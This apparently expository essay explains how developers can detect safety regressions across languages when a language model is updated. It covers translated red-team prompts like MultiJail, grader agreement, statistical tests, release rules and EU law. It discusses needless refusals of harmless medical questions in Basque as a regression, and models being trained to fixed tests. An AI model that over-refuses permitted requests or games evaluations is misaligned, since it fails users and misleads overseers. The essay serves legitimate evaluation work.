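If an update raised the share of negative votes in a language from 31% to 36%, the developer would need about 660 votes from before the update and 660 from after it to distinguish the rise from chance. At MDN's voting rate, that means about 20,000 answers in each period. The developer might collect that many in English almost immediately but wait months for them in Basque, and may have released another version by then.

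A thumbs-down also doesn't show whether the problem was a needless refusal, poor grammar or a rude tone. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of feedback features in chatbots, argues that developers should do less to fit answers to individual preferences and more to support discussion with the different groups that AI affects. For a small language, this could mean asking a group of speakers what has changed instead of waiting for enough votes.

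Written complaints contain more detail, but they can be weak evidence that anything changed. In the hypothetical Basque case, where over-refusal of medical questions rises from 4% to 8%, a person who asks 20 harmless medical questions has an 81% chance of getting at least one refusal after the update, compared with 56% without it. A complaint about one refusal is therefore only slightly more likely if the model has regressed. Ten Basque speakers who each asked the same set of questions before and after an update would provide much better evidence.

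Users may also blame the wrong model. The Decoder reported that some people who had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT found that another model had answered. Even venting about work or describing violence in a fantasy game could trigger the switch. If the system that routes messages between models misclassified emotion in Basque, it could send harmless messages to a more restrictive model, and a Basque speaker might reasonably but wrongly conclude that GPT-4o had become more cautious.

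Developers have the records needed to resolve this, but privacy rules limit how they can use them. Anthropic says its privacy controls made the 2025 faults harder to investigate, because engineers have limited access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. Speakers of a small language may need these controls more than most people, since it can be easier to identify someone in a small community. But the controls also make unreported problems harder to investigate.

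Automated analysis, as in the study of Claude's values, can summarize conversations without staff having to read them. Outside researchers may also get some access. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If a similar project covered smaller languages, researchers could check whether refusals in Welsh rose after an update, even if few Welsh speakers had complained.

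## Writing and grading tests in languages with few resources

To find regressions before users complain, a developer has to test minority languages directly, which requires prompts in those languages and a way to grade the answers. Faulty prompts or grading can hide a regression or falsely suggest one.

Giving the old and new versions the same prompts and the same grader cancels out only the faults that affect both versions equally. Suppose a mistranslation turns a harmful Basque prompt into a harmless one, and the grader model is given only the English original. The old version is weak in Basque and gives a confused reply, which the grader counts as safe. The new version is more fluent and answers the harmless question properly, which the grader counts as unsafe. The test shows a regression, although the update only improved the model's Basque. If the grader is given the Basque prompt instead,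 it will pass both answers, but the prompt still cannot show whether the new version has stopped refusing the harmful request.

### Mistranslations in MultiJail

Such errors occur even in MultiJail, the set of harmful prompts used for much of the evidence on refusals. For their study of ten languages, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate the translations of all 315 prompts. They rated 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. The table shows some of the worst errors and the share of models' answers that the grader counted as safe.

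| Subject of the English prompt | Language | Subject of the translation | Safe answers |
| - | - | - | - |
| Hot-wiring a car | Bengali | Warming a car | 42.9% |
| Selling drugs to children | Bengali | Selling medicine to children | 69.6% |
| Drugging someone's drink | Chinese | Secretly drinking someone's drink | 91.1% |

The low figure for the car prompt may mean that the grader mistook ordinary advice for help with theft. If so, a new version that was more helpful about cars would look less safe. The figure for the drink prompt, however, could stay near 91% even if a new version became willing to help drug someone.

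Some prompts are harder to answer safely in a particular language than the model and the language would predict. Across the nine translated languages, translation quality explained only about 1% of these prompt-specific differences. Bad translations are too rare to explain more, but they matter for individual prompts. The hot-wiring prompt had the five largest differences, in Swahili, Bengali, Thai, Javanese and Korean. Translation may not fully explain even these, since the Thai version isn't among the severe mistranslations the study lists.

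Some problems remain even when the translation is good. The speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme differences and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. One was a request for a US politician's Social Security number, an identifier with no direct equivalent in some countries.

Software that scores translations is a poor substitute for ratings by people who speak the language. On average, its scores correlated with the speakers' ratings at 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

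### Translating, adapting or writing prompts

A tester can translate English prompts, adapt them to local life, or ask speakers to write new ones. Any of these can reveal a regression within a language, but the tester also needs matching English prompts to calculate how much the change differs from the change in English.

| Source of prompts | Comparison with English | Local problems |
| - | - | - |
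| Translated from English | Direct, if the meaning survives | Misses those with no English counterpart |
| Adapted to local life | Possible if the tester also keeps literal versions | Finds some |
| Written by speakers | Only if someone also translates them into English | Best chance of finding them |

Translating the same prompts is the obvious way to measure whether a model's behavior shifts more in some languages than in others, but a single word can make the prompts no longer equivalent. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the joint testing exercise led by Singapore, which covered two open models and ten languages. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a more neutral request to "copy" it. The Telugu prompts from one Japanese dataset were translated through English, so any error in the English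 carried over. The Farsi prompts were formal, though people may write to a chatbot in a substantially different, informal style.

Even a perfect translation of an English test covers only the problems its writers thought of. It can miss harms that have no English counterpart, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

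Oppong and colleagues had native speakers correct literal translations of the prompts, then rewrite them with local expressions. The speakers followed shared guidelines and checked one another's work. The researchers kept both the literal and the rewritten prompts, so they could separate the effect of the language from the effect of the local setting.

Adapting a test also requires deciding which community's local circumstances it should reflect. In the joint exercise, the Cantonese prompts used the Hong Kong dialect, but the person grading the answers applied Canadian law. One prompt asked for help infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright has expired in Canada, so the request was no longer harmful.

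Prompts written by local people can reveal problems that translated tests don't cover. In a challenge held by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, over 350 participants from nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes in models' answers in regional languages and documented more than 1,000. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* says that a single everyday prompt was often enough to produce one.

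### A West African test with 14 prompts

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tests refusals with 14 harmful prompts in each of four languages: Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Igala has about 2 million speakers and doesn't appear in any major multilingual test. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

The West African prompts are valuable because they use settings a local person might choose, such as folklore, traditional medicine and stories about kings. The English prompts are blunter, with one asking outright how to prepare a poison, so the gap in refusal rates may come partly from the storytelling rather than the language. Faruna argues that language is the main factor but gives no separate refusal rates for English prompts with the same framing. Translating the West African prompts into English would be a simple check.

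With 14 prompts, each is worth 7 percentage points, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three prompts. Faruna recommends at least 50 prompts per language, and also a review by other native speakers because the current set depends on one researcher's knowledge of four cultures.

Grading is a bigger problem for anyone reusing the test after an update. A program counts an answer as a refusal if it is very short or contains an English phrase such as "I cannot", so it can mistake a longer refusal in Yoruba for compliance. If an update made Gemini refuse in Yoruba instead of English, the measured refusal rate could fall even though the model refused just as often. This could easily happen, because models often reply in English to prompts in other languages. In the joint exercise, one model did so for over 75% of Telugu prompts.

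### Prompts that mix languages

Many people mix languages when they write, as in the Somali prompts with words borrowed from English. A test that translates whole prompts doesn't show which part of a prompt affects the model. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separated the request, such as "write a script", from the harmful operation, such as exploiting a security flaw. It translated one part into Spanish or Chinese and left the rest in English.

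The table shows how much more often models refused when the request was in the other language than when the harmful operation was.

| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
| - | - | - |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 points | −0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 points | +2.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.5 points | +1.6 points |

Only Mistral's difference in Spanish remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The harmful part was also longer, so the effect may come from the amount of translated text. On 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, the differences ranged from −8 to +6 points and could all be due to chance. With so few prompts, the study can't show whether mixing languages affects over-refusal.

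Zhou and colleagues narrowed a sample of 300 harmful prompts to 190, partly by using a language model to check whether each translation preserved the original intent. The filtering removed all 45 copyright prompts and 17 of the 20 about chemical and biological harms. The model even rejected 24 copyright prompts that were still in their original English. Since regressions can be concentrated in one subject, as Anthropic found with illegal drugs, testers who use an automatic filter could lose the prompts that would have revealed one.

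### How well graders agree

Most large tests rely on grader models, which may themselves be weak in the language. One way to check them is to have several grade the same answers. Simple agreement is misleading when most answers are safe. If two graders each mark 90% of answers safe at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which works for any number of graders, corrects for this:

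$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Chance-level agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 9,450 answers:

| Language | Fleiss' kappa |
| - | - |
| Korean | 0.803 |
| Italian | 0.781 |
| English | 0.777 |
| Vietnamese | 0.733 |
| Thai | 0.725 |
| Arabic | 0.717 |
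| Swahili | 0.717 |
| Chinese | 0.713 |
| Bengali | 0.676 |
| Javanese | 0.658 |

Agreement was lowest in two low-resource languages, but Swahili did slightly better than Chinese.

Graders can also agree and all be wrong, so people have to check some of the answers. In the Stanford study, two people's labels matched GPT-5.2's on every Swahili answer checked, but there were only 30, and the researchers read them through Google Translate.

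Kappa can also measure how consistently a grader gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that Fu and Liu tested five graders this way in 25 languages and found an average kappa of only about 0.3, with worse results in low-resource languages. Training a grader for multilingual use didn't prevent the drop. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out that even a consistent grader may be systematically wrong.

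### How grading errors distort a change

A grader's sensitivity is the share of bad answers that it catches, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for their effect on a measured rate:

$$\text{observed} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity})$$

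In the Basque case, over-refusal rises from 4% to 8%. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the observed rate is 0.7 × 4% + 10% = 12.8% before the update and 0.7 × 8% + 10% = 15.6% after it. Both observed rates are much higher than the true rates, but the observed rise is only 2.8 points instead of 4.

Graders that are more accurate in English also distort the measured uneven shift. If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 in English, a 4-point rise in over-refusal in English would appear as 3.8 points. If over-refusal rose by 4 points in both languages, the measured rise would be about a point smaller for Basque speakers.

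A tester can solve the formula for the true rate, a correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The correction requires the grader's error rates, and estimating those requires answers in that language that people have already graded.

A fair comparison of two model versions requires the same version of the grader for both, because graders differ in strictness. When Zhang and colleagues switched the grader from GPT-5.2 to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the unsafe response rate for the same GPT-4o mini answers rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. A tester who changed graders between model versions could mistake that increase for a regression. In a pilot by Zhou and colleagues, changing the grader raised Gemini's unsafe response rate from 6.4% to 17.4%. But the measured effect of translating the harmful part of a prompt fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 points, so comparisons within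 one grader were much more stable than the unsafe response rates.

Using the same grader for both models still doesn't guarantee that its errors will be equal on both. For example, in the joint exercise, people and a grader model each scored two models' responses to 400 Japanese prompts. These were different models, not successive versions, but the same arithmetic applies to versions.

| Answers out of 400 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference |
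| - | - | - | - |
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 | −51 |
| Unacceptable, according to the grader | 41 | 11 | −30 |
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 | +72 |
| Refusals, according to the grader | 67 | 150 | +83 |

The grader understated the difference between the two models in unacceptable answers and overstated the difference in refusals. It recognized 44% of one model's refusals and 67% of the other's, a gap too large to be due to chance.

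*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes between using one shared correction and measuring the grader's errors separately for each model. Here, the grader caught 47% of the two models' unacceptable answers. Correcting both models' results with that figure would change the difference from −30 to −64, but people found a difference of −51. It's therefore safer for people to grade a sample of answers from both the old and the new version.

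### Where people and the grader disagreed

In six of the ten languages in the joint exercise, people and the grader disagreed on more than 5% of labels: 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. A language with plenty of text can still be hard to grade, since Japanese had the highest rate while Swahili was below 5%. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because some languages had only part of the prompts.

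The most common cause of grading errors was answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the grader often passed. In Farsi, the grader missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, since a blunt refusal can seem impolite. An update that made a model more polite in Farsi could therefore make it appear to refuse less often.

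Details that a translator might change also affected the grader's verdicts. It accepted an English story about a man called Caleb who defended his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, in which the hero had an Afghan name.

Human reviewers can be unreliable too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Telugu and Farsi had one reviewer each. The Japanese reviewers could see which model had written an answer and the grader model's decision, which may have made them agree with the grader more often. A follow-up exercise on AI agents, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two grader models and collected more detailed labels.

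### Grading honesty and character

Refusals are the easiest of the three behaviors to grade. Zhou and colleagues compared their main grader with agreed human labels on 185 answers. The grader matched the labels on 182 answers for refusal and on 178 for whether the answer gave harmful help. Graders can usually recognize a refusal from the text alone, but they need some knowledge of the subject to judge whether an answer helps.

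Grading honesty requires even more knowledge, because a false answer can be fluent and polite. The grader in the joint exercise often missed invented details in Malay answers, including a button that didn't exist. Speakers of the language need to prepare correct answers in advance, and for local questions they may have to consult local sources instead of translating an English answer key.

A model's character can't be graded against an answer key. When asked about denying girls an education, one model condemned the idea strongly in English but disagreed only mildly in Farsi. Both answers passed because the test checked only whether they were acceptable. A developer could detect a change in character by showing speakers unlabeled answers from the old and new versions side by side and asking which is warmer or more candid.

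Such comparisons may also be easier for grader models. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study in which the average kappa between people and a grader was 0.49 for choosing between two answers and 0.31 for scoring them one at a time. Agreement was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, so speakers would still have to do much of this work in small languages. The order of the answers can affect a grader's choice, so a tester should present each pair in both orders.

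### What the work asks of speakers

The speakers in these studies were often volunteers, co-authors or government staff. A developer who tests every release needs people who can do the work repeatedly, and should pay them for correcting translations, writing prompts, grading answers and settling disagreements. If two people each graded 400 answers from the old version and 400 from the new one, at three minutes per answer, they would need 80 hours in total.

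Some of the material is unpleasant, so Zhang and colleagues warned their speakers about the harmful prompts in advance and let them stop at any time. Paid workers also need to be able to stop without losing pay for work they've already done. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fluency isn't enough for high-risk subjects. For example, a Basque speaker can recognize a refusal to give a painkiller dose, but may need a Basque-speaking doctor to judge whether the dose in an answer is safe.

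Speakers may also have little influence over the test. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya's participants in the joint exercise graded the Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili analysis, but did not choose the models or define the measures. The paper calls this "extractive collaboration". A developer could instead pay speakers to help decide what to test and what counts as a good answer before translation starts.

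## Running a per-language comparison before release

Once a developer has checked prompts and speakers to grade the answers, it can look for regressions before a new version goes out. The comparison has seven steps:

1. Choose the languages, and not only by traffic.
2. Fix the prompts, settings and grader before looking at any results.
3. Give both versions every prompt several times.
4. Compare the versions prompt by prompt in each language.
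5. Have speakers read the answers that flipped and a sample of those that didn't.
6. Decide whether to release, under a rule written in advance.
7. Keep testing after release.

### Choosing the languages

A developer who chooses test languages by traffic alone will never test Basque. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum also recommends considering the number of speakers, how little text is available in a language, the variety of language families and scripts, and the chance that attackers will exploit weak safeguards. Basque has few speakers, but it would qualify on two of these grounds because it has little text and no known relatives.

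The brief suggests three tiers: full coverage for priority languages, basic coverage for some others, and minimum safety coverage for low-resource languages. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, because an attacker can use any of them. The brief is guidance on emerging practice, not evidence that companies already test this way. It concerns only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and doesn't discuss comparing versions. Minimum safety coverage for Basque might catch dangerous answers, but it would miss a doubling of needless refusals.

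A developer could test a fixed core of languages at every release and rotate the rest. A language added later still gets a full comparison, because the developer can run the old model version on the new prompts.

### Keeping everything else the same

The developer needs to test both versions with the same prompts, sampling settings, thinking limits and grader version. If the update also changes the system prompt or a safety classifier, the developer should test both the bare model and the whole product. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separate tests of this kind because they show which part failed.

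A common objection to fixed tests is that developers will train to them. If the Basque prompts end up in the training data, the scores will improve whether or not Basque speakers get better answers. The brief therefore recommends protecting test sets and regularly replacing the prompts. It also warns that a translated test can leak through its English original. This could distort the uneven shift, because a model that has seen the English prompts may improve more on them than on the translations. Replacing prompts does not harm the comparison as long as both model versions answer the new ones.

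One answer per prompt is a noisy measure, so Zhang and colleagues at Stanford used ten. They chose that number after running a simulation in which a single factor determined how safe each model was. That factor explained 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 English multiple-choice questions ten times each. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, but accuracy on about 425 individual questions reliably rose or fell by Cacioli's measure. Comparing a single deterministic answer from each version missed 42% of these changes, and 25% of the changes it did find were noise by the same measure.

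The measure is lenient, though, because it counts a difference of two correct answers in ten as reliable. If both versions get a question right half the time, a difference that large would appear by chance in about half of comparisons, so the 42% is probably too high. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question would often be enough, but ten is safer in low-resource languages, where models are less consistent.

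### The Basque case with 400 prompts

In the hypothetical Basque case, over-refusal of medical questions rises from 4% to 8%. Suppose the developer tests 400 harmless medical questions and counts a question as refused if most of its ten answers are refusals. The old version refuses 16 questions and the new one 32. The new version refuses 20 that the old one answered, and answers 4 that the old one refused.

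McNemar's test uses only the prompts that flipped. If the update had no overall effect, flips in the two directions would be equally likely, like heads and tails. With $b$ newly refused questions and $c$ newly answered ones, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(20-4)^2}{20+4} = 10.7$$

Chance alone would produce a result this extreme about one time in a thousand ($p \approx 0.001$).

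With only 50 questions, the same rates would give two or three newly refused questions and perhaps one newly answered. The exact version of the test, which suits small counts, needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% threshold. The developer would get a significant result only about one time in forty, even though refusals had doubled.

Speakers should then read both answers to each of the 24 flipped questions, without knowing which version wrote which. If they found that the grader had misread 8 of the 20 new refusals, 12 would remain against 4 flips in the other direction, and $p$ would rise to about 0.05. They also need to read the answers to a random sample of the other questions, because a grader that fails to recognize Basque refusals would miss flips.

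Majority verdicts miss some changes. If the old version refused a question once in ten attempts and the new one refuses it four times in ten, the majority verdict stays the same, so the question doesn't count as a flip. Averaging the ten answers to each question and testing the differences between versions is a better way to measure the overall change. The flips are most useful for choosing which answers speakers read.

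### How many prompts a smaller change needs

The required number of prompts depends on the net change and on how many prompts flip in either direction. Score each prompt +1 if the new version newly fails it, −1 if it newly succeeds and 0 otherwise. If a share $f$ of prompts flip and the net change is $\delta$, the average score is $\delta$ and the variance is $f - \delta^2$. The standard error over $N$ prompts is therefore

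$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f-\delta^2}{N}}$$

For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level, $\delta$ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for $N$, and ignoring $\delta^2$ because it is much smaller than $f$, gives

$$N \approx \frac{2.8^2 f}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.05}{0.02^2} = 980$$

Detecting a 2-point change takes about 980 prompts when 5% of prompts flip. Detecting the 4-point rise in the Basque case, where 6% flip, takes only about 290.

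*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the full formula for the number of prompts needed and shows how much using the same prompts for both models reduces that number. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the usual formula for separate sets of prompts required a median of 2.15 times as many prompts. Kotawala also found that three of five common formulas and calculators give half the correct number if the user applies a standard correction for paired data to their output.

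The figure of 980 assumes that prompts flip independently. Ten questions about the same drug may flip together, in which case they carry less information than ten unrelated ones. An uneven shift is harder to measure than a regression because the English result adds noise. If 5% of prompts flip independently in each language, detecting a 2-point uneven shift takes about 1,960 prompts per language.

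### Correcting for 150 tests

Testing three behaviors in fifty languages requires 150 tests. If the update changed nothing, a 5% threshold would still produce an average of 7.5 false alarms, about half of which would look like regressions. False alarms tend to occur together when tests share data. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), six comparisons among four models would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if they were independent, but the chance was about 19% in a simulation.

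The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but each test now has to reach $p < 0.00033$, and the Basque result no longer counts as significant. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change, the developer would need about 2,450 prompts instead of 980. The extra prompts are hardest to get in small languages, where few people can write or check them.

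The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The developer ranks the 150 $p$-values from smallest to largest, compares the $k$-th with $0.05k/150$, and flags every result up to the last one that passes. The developer would flag the Basque result if at least three other tests had $p$-values as small, for example because Welsh, Irish and Yoruba had also clearly got worse, but not if Basque alone had regressed.

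In practice, the correction can leave most results unchanged. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) applied it to 4,992 comparisons across 12 languages, and only 27 results lost significance. But that study compares models and languages, and the differences between two versions of a model may be much smaller.

A second test may suit small languages better. The developer could flag every result below the ordinary 5% threshold and retest only those on new prompts. Of the 7.5 expected false alarms, usually none would be flagged again. With 400 questions each time, a real regression like the Basque one has about a 90% chance of detection in each round, and just over 80% in both. The developer would need unused prompts in every language, but would grade answers to them only where the first round flagged a result.

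### Pooling languages

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, prefer to analyze all the groups together. Their method, partial pooling, moves each group's result toward the average, and moves it further when the group has little data. For a language's measured change $y$ and the group average $\mu$, the pooled estimate is

$$w\,y + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

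Here $s$ is the typical variation in the true changes between languages, and $e$ is the standard error of this language's result.

Pooling prevents many false alarms. Gelman and colleagues simulated eight schools whose true results differed only slightly. Ordinary comparisons between schools were statistically significant 7% of the time, and 63% of those were in the right direction. With pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those were in the right direction.

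Partial pooling can also hide a regression in one small language. Suppose over-refusal rises by an average of 0.5 points across languages, with a standard deviation of 1 point between languages, and the measured rise in Basque is 4 points. With 400 Basque prompts, the standard error is 1.2 points and the pooled estimate for Basque is a rise of 1.9 points. With 100 prompts, the estimate falls to 1.0. The method assumes that languages change in similar ways, and a regression in Basque alone breaks that assumption.

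Pooling results helps most when related languages change in the same way. If over-refusal rises by 2 percentage points in Welsh, Irish and Breton and the developer has 300 prompts in each, a test of one language alone has about a one in three chance of detecting the rise. Combining the three raises that chance to about 77%, or somewhat less if the prompts are translations of one another and their results change together.

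However, relatedness is an imperfect guide to which languages to pool, since refusals transfer poorly from Latvian to Lithuanian. Basque has no relatives to pool with, and it can depart from the general pattern. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested whether models' answers are more alike than people's, and in one comparison between models, Basque showed a significant difference in the opposite direction from that pattern. A developer should therefore also publish the unpooled results and retest any language where they look bad.

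*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package from the UK AI Security Institute for this kind of analysis, which can handle fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical models give less biased estimates than simpler methods but remain rare in AI evaluation. These models can't make up for missing evidence. When there is little data, the developer can still report the change with its margin of error, but should call the result inconclusive instead of reporting no change.

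### What the comparison would cost

With 1,000 prompts for each of three behaviors, ten answers per prompt, 50 languages and two versions, the developer would need

$$1{,}000 \times 3 \times 10 \times 50 \times 2 = 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ responses}$$

Zhang and colleagues graded 1.9 million responses for an academic study, so grading 3 million is feasible for a large company. If the average response had 500 tokens (pieces of words) and a million tokens cost $10, generating the responses would cost $15,000. Grading would add to that, but people's time would cost much more, assuming that 5% of prompts flip and that two people read each answer, at three minutes per answer.

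| Work | Amount per language | Hours for 50 languages |
| - | - | - |
| Checking translations, once | 3,000 prompts at 5 minutes each | 12,500 |
| Reading flips, every release | Old and new answers to 150 prompts | 1,500 |
| Reading other answers, every release | Old and new answers to 100 prompts | 1,000 |

At $50 an hour, the translations would cost $625,000 once, and the reading would cost $125,000 per release. The developer of a leading model can afford that, but a small laboratory might not be able to.

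A cheaper first round, with 300 prompts per behavior and three answers to each, would take 270,000 responses. It would probably detect a 4-point rise but usually miss a 2-point one. Testing in stages is therefore a better way to limit cost than testing only in English.

### Three release rules

A developer needs to choose a release rule before seeing the results, or it may be tempted to excuse whatever the new version does. The table applies three possible rules to hypothetical over-refusal rates. The fixed floor is a minimum standard, here at most 10% over-refusal in any language. "No worse than before" allows a rise of up to 1 point over the old version, and "no worse than English" lets a language's rate exceed English's by up to 3 points in the new version.

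| English, old → new | Basque, old → new | Fixed floor | No worse than before | No worse than English |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| 3% → 2% | 4% → 8% | Release | Block | Block |
| 3% → 7% | 4% → 8% | Release | Block | Release |
| 3% → 2% | 20% → 14% | Block | Release | Block |
| 5% → 2% | 6% → 6% | Release | Release | Block |

Only the "no worse than before" rule blocks both updates that make Basque worse. The fixed floor allows both, and in the third row it would block an update that improves Basque because the language started so far behind. It also treats 9.9% and 10.1% as different, although a test may not be able to distinguish them. Luettgau and colleagues make the same criticism of fixed risk thresholds.

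A "no worse than English" requirement would block the fourth update, even though that update harms nobody. The requirement is a good long-term goal for closing language gaps but a poor condition for a single release.

"No worse than before" has a weakness too, because it lets small regressions add up. Ten updates that each raise over-refusal by 0.9 points would all pass, but together they would add 9 points. The developer should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older one. It would be sensible to apply "no worse than before" to every behavior and add a strict floor for the most dangerous unsafe responses.

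The rule must also cover inconclusive results. If the developer blocks a release only when the test finds a statistically significant regression, a release will nearly always pass a test of 50 prompts. The developer could instead require evidence that any rise is smaller than, say, 2 percentage points, so that a release can't pass just because too few prompts were tested. If 5% of prompts flip between versions but the overall rate is unchanged, the test needs about 980 prompts to give the release an 80% chance of passing.

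The stricter rule could also tempt a developer to stop officially supporting Basque. Publishing the list of tested languages at each release would at least make that visible.

### What to do when a language fails

The developer can retrain the new version with more examples in the affected language. In Shin and Hwang's experiments, adding English safety examples prevented nearly all the damage to Korean refusals but did little for Swahili on Qwen. The developer then has to repeat the comparison in every language, because a fix for Basque could harm another language. The Basque comparison also needs new prompts, in case the retraining taught the model to handle only the old ones.

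Delaying the release gives time for this but also keeps improvements from everyone else. A clear rise in Basque answers that help people make weapons would justify a delay, while a 4-point rise in needless refusals might not if the update also fixes a serious security flaw.

Another option is to keep the old version for Basque and release the new one in other languages. Sheng and Lu tested a more selective approach, using the old model only for the 10% of requests whose answers were most likely to have got worse. This produced a clear net gain in only one of their three cases, a coding test that improved by 1.8 points. In the other two, the old model corrected some of the new model's errors, but its mistakes on requests that the new model handled well largely offset those gains. No single signal reliably predicted which answers would get worse across tasks.

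Routing by language is simpler, because the developer only has to identify the language of each request. It could still misroute messages that mix Basque and Spanish. The developer would also have to run two models, and Basque speakers would miss the new version's improvements, so routing makes sense only as a temporary measure.

If the developer releases the new version in Basque anyway, it should disclose the regression in Basque, with the old and new refusal rates and a date for the next test. A clinic that relies on the model could then keep using an older snapshot, if one is still available.

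After release, the developer can rerun a small set of prompts whenever it changes the system prompt, a classifier or the routing. It could also randomly give some Basque users the old version and others the new one. Detecting a rise from 4% to 8% this way requires about 550 harmless medical requests per version, which could take a long time to collect in Basque. To check for changes in character, the developer could repeat the kind of value profile that Anthropic has proposed running before release.

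### Training with fewer negative flips

Developers can also try to prevent regressions during training. Many methods use distillation, in which the new model learns partly by imitating the old one. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) adapts this idea to language models fine-tuned for a particular task with LoRA.

The researchers first fine-tuned the new base model in the usual way, then trained it further on the same task. At each token in the training text, they checked whether the model being trained predicted the token correctly. If it did, they trained it to match the new fine-tuned model's probabilities. Otherwise, they trained it to match the old model's. This reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The tests covered language understanding, common sense, math and summaries, but not refusals or differences between languages.

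Echterhoff and colleagues also want models to stay consistent when both versions are wrong, because people learn to work around a model's mistakes. A Basque speaker who knows how to reword a question that the old version refuses may have to find a new wording after an update. But a new version that imitates the old one would also keep its faults, such as complying with harmful Basque requests, so a developer would want it to imitate only answers that speakers have approved.

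Adding categories to a classifier can make it misclassify items near a category boundary. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method that protects accuracy on the old categories, though the classifier may learn the new ones less well.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) is more relevant to over-refusal. It trains a model to decline unanswerable questions about images, and sets the threshold for declining based on how many previously correct answers would be lost. A similar method could limit new refusals in each language, but a threshold based only on English examples might be wrong for Basque.

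### Whether any law requires such a test

The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognize the need for evaluations in under-represented languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. In the EU, the most advanced models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to comply, and the relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

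Under the code, developers are to assess systemic risks before release and report how test scores compare across model versions. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that weakens the case that its risks are acceptable has to complete a new assessment before releasing the change. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer may have to withhold, restrict or recall the model. These provisions could give developers reason to test dangerous requests in several languages, but the code's first nine commitments don't mention testing by language. Needless refusals in Basque probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk.

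The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks, and the assessment "shall take into account specific regional or linguistic aspects", including those specific to one member state, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reported in August that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

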